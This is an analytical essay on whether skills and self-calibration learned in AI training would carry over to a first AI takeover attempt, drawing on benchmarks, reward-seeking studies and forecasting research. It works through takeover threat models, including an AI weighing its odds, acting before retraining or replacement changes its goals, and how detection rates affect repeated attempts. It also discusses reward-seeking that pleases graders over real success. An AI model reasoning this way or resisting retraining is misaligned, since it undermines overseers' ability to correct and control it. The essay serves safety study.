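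The table shows how quickly AI scores rose during 2026. The technology news site The Decoder reported the August scores of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The GPT-6 Astra results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's score with a special setup, and in November the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted ARC Prize's figure for the standard setup.

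| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Developer's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| August | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| August | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The two setups differ mainly in memory. In the standard one, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. OpenAI's settings also preserve its hidden reasoning between turns. GPT-6 Astra scored 37 points higher with those settings, so much of its success depended on keeping track of what it had already worked out. A forecaster who answers a single question has much less need to do this.

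The scores show that a general-purpose model can become competent at unfamiliar games, but not how much those games differed from its training. ARC Prize kept most of the games private and made them differ from the public ones, but a developer could still train a model on many similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that something like this happened with the two previous versions of the test. For example, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched numbers to the colours used in those puzzles without being told the code. If developers trained their models on similar games in 2026, the scores show transfer within a family of games, which is narrower than competence at new tasks in general.

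The games are also unlike one-shot acts because players learn the rules by making mistakes. One of the controls undoes the previous move. Human testers had a single session with each game but could restart the current level at any time. On the official test, ARC Prize stops an AI system once it has used five times as many actions as the human median. An early competition had looser limits, and *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) puts the maximum at 96,000 steps per game. The two best systems in that competition won by trying as many actions as they could until something worked, which would be useless in an act with no second attempt.

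Recent models rely less on trial and error. With OpenAI's settings, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. In a separate test that let it write programs, it modelled the patrols of moving guards in a maze and checked its predictions against what it saw. An agent that does this makes many small forecasts during a single act and can correct itself as it goes, because the game shows the result of each move immediately and its rules stay the same. The guards do not study the player and change their methods, as the defenders on the two beaches would. A stricter test would count only the games that a system wins without undoing a move, losing a life or restarting a level.

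### What training can strengthen

The games test whether a system can succeed within one session, but a one-shot act requires success on the first attempt. AI developers can measure first-attempt success separately from success over repeated attempts. For the latter, they have a model attempt each task k times and record the share of tasks it solves at least once, known as pass@k. A model that solves a task on one attempt in ten has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts. That model can do the task, but it would be a poor choice for someone who needed it done the first time.

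*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, uses pass@k over 32 attempts to test whether reinforcement learning extends what a model can do or makes it do on its first attempt what it could already do occasionally. The average task score of the model trained for office work rose from 69.3% to 80.3%. The score it was trained to maximise, which subtracts penalties for such things as repeating a command, rose from 58.9% to 80.2%, and about half of that gain came from avoiding penalties rather than solving more tasks.

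Learning to succeed reliably at tasks it once completed only occasionally is valuable preparation for a model facing a one-shot act. But the model improves by attempting the same training tasks many times, so whether it succeeds on its first try at an unfamiliar task depends on how much its learned habits help there.

Training of this kind can only strengthen what the model already does at least occasionally. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how a behaviour spreads under GRPO, the algorithm that also trained several of the AI forecasters. If the behaviour appears in a fraction π of attempts, and those attempts score better than others by an average of A on a standardised scale, then each batch of training increases the log of its weight by

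κη × π × A,

where κη is a constant that sets the speed of learning. A behaviour found in 1% of attempts therefore grows a tenth as fast as an equally useful one found in 10%, and a behaviour that never appears does not grow at all. In a small simulation, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) likewise found that a trait could not spread if none of the available actions displayed it, even if it would have gone along with high reward.

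This seems to leave little room for invention, but training may still lead to new combinations. Suppose a plan requires three habits, each of which appears independently in 10% of attempts. All three appear together in one attempt in 1,000, so a developer may never see the combination. If training on separate tasks raises each habit to 90%, all three appear together in 73% of attempts, and an agent could carry out a plan it had never practised as a whole. This assumes that the habits still work when combined, which training on separate tasks does not check.

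### What varied training favours

Habits that helped on many different tasks are the most likely to carry over to new ones. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and tests it in several training setups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments.

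Suppose training consists of 1,000 updates. If all the tasks are of one kind, a trick that works only on those tasks and a strategy that works on any task each have 1,000 chances to grow. If the updates are split evenly among 100 kinds of task, the trick for each kind has only 10 chances, while the general strategy still has 1,000. The general strategy can then overtake the tricks even if it starts out much rarer.

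This supports step four to some extent, because training on many different tasks should strengthen general habits that would help with an act nobody has practised, such as making a plan, checking each step and trying another route when one fails. However, van der Weij and colleagues give reward-seeking as an example of a strategy that works across environments. A reward-seeking model works out what the grader will reward and does that, whatever the task was supposed to be. *Physics of RL* presents a toy mathematical model in which reward-seeking comes to dominate if training is varied enough, however rare it was at first.

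The evidence from real models is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader preferred one thing and its users or developers preferred another. Later versions followed the grader's preference more. But vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an openly documented model, in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and did not find the effect. More reinforcement learning does not always produce measurable reward-seeking. Neither experiment tests the prediction about variety, because neither varied the range of training tasks while holding everything else fixed.

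Every training task has a grader, so learning to please graders helps on all of them. A one-shot act in the outside world may have no grader, and a model that had done well mainly by pleasing graders could then do much worse than expected from its training scores. A model that had learned to check its work and recover from errors would keep more of its advantage. Both models could have the same average score in training, so telling them apart would take tasks on which what pleases the grader differs from what actually succeeds.

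## Whether the evidence carries over to a first AI takeover attempt

Many AI safety researchers worry that an AI system might try to take so much power from humans that people could no longer stop or correct it. The system would never have carried out the whole plan before, and it would get no second chance, because people who stopped it would shut it down or retrain it. The evidence on forecasting and training bears on whether an AI that had practised only on other things would be good at this, and whether it could judge its own chances. Whether an AI would want to try is a separate question.

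Nobody has observed an AI takeover attempt, and no published study seems to cover every step of the reasoning from forecasting records to such an attempt. Any answer has to combine evidence from other tasks with inference.

### One try for humans and one for the AI

Writers on AI safety use the phrase "first critical try" for the first time people run an AI that could take over if it chose to. If its goals are wrong, people may never get to correct the mistake. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) compares the problem to launching a space probe. (ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is AI far more capable than people.) NASA lost contact with its Mars Observer after 330 days of flight, three days before the probe should have entered orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidizer vapours leaked past a valve during the flight and exploded when the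 engine restarted. NASA knew the physics, but no test on Earth could fully reproduce 11 months of weightlessness.

Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn from weaker AI, but he argues that they can safely experiment only on AI too weak to defeat them, and that it may behave differently from AI that could win. He also rejects the reply that people can fix many small mistakes along the way, noting that a company can redesign a shoe as often as it likes and still get only one chance to survive as a business.

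The same reasoning also applies to the AI. Before its attempt, it has only experienced a world in which it was not trying to take over and people were not trying to stop it. If it misjudges how they will react, it will find out too late.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay asked whether the first takeover attempt would therefore probably fail. One person replied that the difference in intelligence removes the problem, just as an adult playing a single game of chess against a baby has nothing to fear. The commenter answered that society is far less predictable than chess, and that the first AI to try would have no data on how people respond. Someone else pointed out that both sides in a war get only one try, so the attacker just has to make fewer mistakes than the defender.

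Having only one try makes success harder for both the AI and the people opposing it, so who would win depends mostly on how much more capable the AI is. Yudkowsky is writing about AI vastly smarter than people, for which a single try might be enough. An AI that was better than people at some things and worse at others would have much less room for error.

The AI may also get more than one try. One commenter guesses between 10 and 1,000, and another notes that the number depends on how visible the failures are. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability s, and that people notice a failed attempt with probability d and then prevent any more. The chance that the AI eventually succeeds is

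s/(s + (1 − s)d).

If s is 5%, the AI eventually succeeds about 10% of the time when people notice half of the failures, and 51% of the time when they notice one in twenty. The formula treats the attempts as independent. If they all depend on the same false belief about how people will react, repeating them helps the AI little.

### The case that competence would carry over

Varied training should strengthen general habits such as planning and checking each step, which would be useful in a takeover. Much of a takeover would resemble ordinary work, such as running a long project, coordinating other agents, persuading people and managing money. Companies want AI that does these things well, so models will practise them anyway. GPT-6 Astra's success at games that come without instructions suggests that general habits can help a lot in an unfamiliar setting. But the claim that skill at games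 and office work would carry over to a takeover is an inference that no experiment has tested.

Self-assessment also seems to be trainable. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small language model to state, at every step of a task, how likely it was to succeed at that task. The main tasks were household chores in a text-based simulation. In each of 120 rounds, the model tried four tasks six times each and earned a reward based on the Brier score, which measured how well its stated confidence matched the final outcome. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it did not get worse at the tasks.

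After training, the model could predict from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail. It was worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, and training improved this ability less. In a one-shot act, the first ability would help an AI decide whether to begin, and the second would help it notice that the attempt was going badly and change course. The model was also trained on 2,880 attempts with known outcomes, whereas an AI considering a takeover would have no such outcomes to learn from.

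### Rehearsals for the Moon landing

People sometimes succeed at very hard things the first time. The Moon landing of July 1969 is a common example, though NASA had rehearsed almost all of it. Robotic probes had landed on the Moon, Apollo 8 had carried astronauts around it, Apollo 9 had tested the lander in Earth orbit, and Apollo 10 had flown the lander to within about 15 kilometres of the surface.

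Rehearsal helped even with a surprise. During the real descent, the lander's computer raised an alarm that the crew did not recognise. A few weeks earlier, flight controllers had wrongly called off a simulated landing because of a similar alarm, and had then worked out which alarms they could safely ignore. This time they let the landing continue.

A crash during the first Moon landing would have killed the crew, but NASA could have tried again with another crew, and nobody was trying to stop the landing. It shows that people can succeed at a first attempt when they have practised nearly all of it under similar conditions. An AI could practise parts of a takeover in ordinary work, but a realistic rehearsal of the whole takeover would involve the people it meant to overcome, and they might notice.

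War is a closer comparison because it has an opponent. Yudkowsky uses the fall of France in 1940 as an example of failing when there is only one try. France had spent years building the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along its borders, and expected the Ardennes forest to delay any German attack for at least three days. The Germans came through the forest too fast for the French to respond. But Germany was also attempting something it had never done, and it succeeded. Its army had invaded Poland eight months earlier, so it had recently practiced much of what it needed to do. In 1941 the same army, with even more practice, invaded the Soviet Union and eventually lost.

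Famous successes are also a biased sample of first attempts. The Soviet Union, for example, needed about a dozen tries to land a probe softly on the Moon. An AI that estimated its chances from the Apollo Moon landing and the fall of France would be using a reference class heavily biased toward success.

### The case that it would not carry over

The mathematical guarantee for learning from many tasks covers only new tasks drawn from the same distribution, and a first takeover attempt probably would not be such a task. Even if its parts are familiar, they may interact in ways that did not appear in any training task. Superforecasters' repeated misses on AI progress suggest that being good at ordinary questions does not make a forecaster good at noticing when an old pattern no longer holds.

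Someone who thinks the skill would carry over could answer that whether an act is new depends on how it is described. There are no records of AI takeovers, but there are many of long projects against opposition. However, a broader reference class is less useful for predicting whether a particular plan will work, because it leaves out more of the details that decide the outcome.

Opponents also adapt, as the defenders of the two beaches would. Training tasks with opponents would help, but the AI would be facing whole societies, including people with their own AI systems, and nobody knows how they would respond. The best counterargument is that the defenders would have no practice either, and would have to recognise the attempt in time and agree on what to do. These difficulties would improve the AI's chances, but they wouldn't help it predict what people would do.

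Some errors appear only while a plan is under way, and current agents are bad at anticipating them. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that AI agents halfway through long tasks were 77% confident of success on average, but only 31% of the attempts succeeded. Their confidence was better calibrated at the last step, when they could change little.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three leading models on 100 difficult programming tasks. While one copy of a model worked on a task, another copy estimated its chance of success a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through. Confidence fell over time in 71% of cases for GPT-5.2-Codex and 97% for Claude Opus 4.5. But it fell about as much in attempts that succeeded as in attempts that failed, so the drop was nearly useless as a warning. Gemini 3 Pro was a partial exception,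 as its ability to tell successes from failures rose from chance to 0.64, where 1 is perfect.

Recovery can also fail, because a mistake can disable the means of retrying. In 1982 engineers sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update to help its ageing battery. According to Yudkowsky, the update accidentally overwrote the program that pointed the antenna at its relay in orbit, so the lander could no longer receive corrections.

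The most general objection is that competence comes from practice with clear feedback, as Kahneman and Klein argued for intuition, and an AI would get no feedback on takeovers until it attempted one. It could instead rely on reasoning, or practise in simulations far more than any person could. But a simulation built from the AI's own beliefs about people would repeat any mistakes in those beliefs. NASA lost the Mars Observer even though it understood valves and fuel far better than anyone understands how societies react to a crisis.

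An AI capable of a serious takeover attempt would probably be much stronger than the models in these studies, but greater ability does not reliably bring better self-knowledge. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict whether they would solve 1,140 short programming tasks. All of the models overestimated their success. Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling which tasks they could solve, although successive Claude models did improve.

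### Why a well-calibrated AI might wait

An AI that knew its chances of success could decide not to act, like the agent that needed a 90% chance and correctly believed it had 75%. Barkan and colleagues tested this kind of restraint by offering each model a series of nine programming contracts, each of which paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Each model could solve half of the tasks chosen for it, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. After each contract it accepted, the model learned whether it had succeeded.

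GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its average profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reduced its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious, which let it benefit from its existing ability to tell which tasks it could do, though that ability had not improved. All the models made roughly rational decisions given their own estimates, so the losses came mainly from overconfidence.

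Barkan and colleagues conclude that poor self-knowledge limits the risk from several kinds of misaligned AI for now, but warn that calibration could improve quickly. Kaddour and colleagues' results suggest that part of this improvement might be easy. After reviewing finished work, GPT-5.2-Codex estimated its chance of success at 73% on average, but the true rate was 35%. A simple statistical correction cut its calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. The correction could not help it tell good work from bad, but a model that estimated about 35% for every task would still turn down any gamble that required a 90% chance of success.

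Researchers can make such a correction because they know how the programming tasks turned out. For a takeover, the AI would have to assume that it overestimates its chances by as much as it does on other tasks. It could correct too much, like the Canadian intelligence analysts who became less confident on every test, whether or not they needed to. It would then wait longer than it had to.

Waiting is also risky for the AI. *Can the AI afford to wait*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that further training might change the AI's goals, or that its developers might replace it with another model. Either would be disastrous by the AI's own standards. The essay suggests that the AI would weigh how fast it expects its goals to change against how fast its chances of success are improving, and that the first serious attempt might therefore come from a system that still has obvious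 weaknesses.

A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose an AI's chance of success is 20% now and rises by 10 percentage points a year until it reaches 90%. Each year the AI also runs a fixed risk of losing its opportunity for good, which would be as bad for it as a failed attempt.

| Yearly risk of losing the opportunity | Best time to act | Chance of success at that time | Overall chance, seen from today |
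|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | After 7 years | 90% | 63% |
| 15% | After 4 years | 60% | 31% |
| 40% | Now | 20% | 20% |

Even a perfectly calibrated AI may therefore act on poor odds if it expects to lose its opportunity soon. Overconfidence makes an AI act sooner. In the case with a 15% yearly risk, suppose the AI thinks its current chance of success is 60% when it is really 20%, an error about as large as GPT-5.2-Codex's. It will act at once instead of waiting four years, and will probably fail.

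The AI may also have better options than attacking or waiting. A commenter on the essay argues that it could pursue its goals openly, without a violent takeover, and that this is more likely if the AI is only about as capable as people. If the AI in the 15% case could get a third of what it wants by agreement, it would do better to agree than to plan an attempt with a 31% chance of succeeding. Another commenter doubts that AI would have fixed goals at all. If it didn't, fear of losing them would not push it to act early.

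Two other commenters disagree about whether an AI would make this decision well. One expects any system with more than about a 5% chance of success to think quite rationally. The other replies that it might reason well about the world in general but badly about its own future goals, because nothing in its training had selected for reasoning well about them, and its general rationality might not transfer.

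If there are many AI systems, the most overconfident one is likely to act first. Suppose that 20 systems each have a true chance of success of 75%, that their estimates have independent errors of about 10 percentage points, and that each will act only if it believes its chance is above 90%. The chance that at least one acts is then about 75%. Real systems' errors are probably more similar. The three models in Kaddour and colleagues' study predicted success or failure on programming tasks before work began. They made the same prediction on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. If AI systems' errors are that similar, systems that misjudge their chances may all hold back or all act at about the same time.

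Failed early attempts would warn people, although one commenter on Yudkowsky's essay fears that developers would treat them as ordinary security problems and that later AI systems would learn from them. If AI systems judged their chances more accurately, failed attempts would be rarer and any attempt would be more likely to succeed. Peaceful behaviour would also be harder to interpret, because an AI that wants power but knows it would fail may act the same way as one that does not want power.
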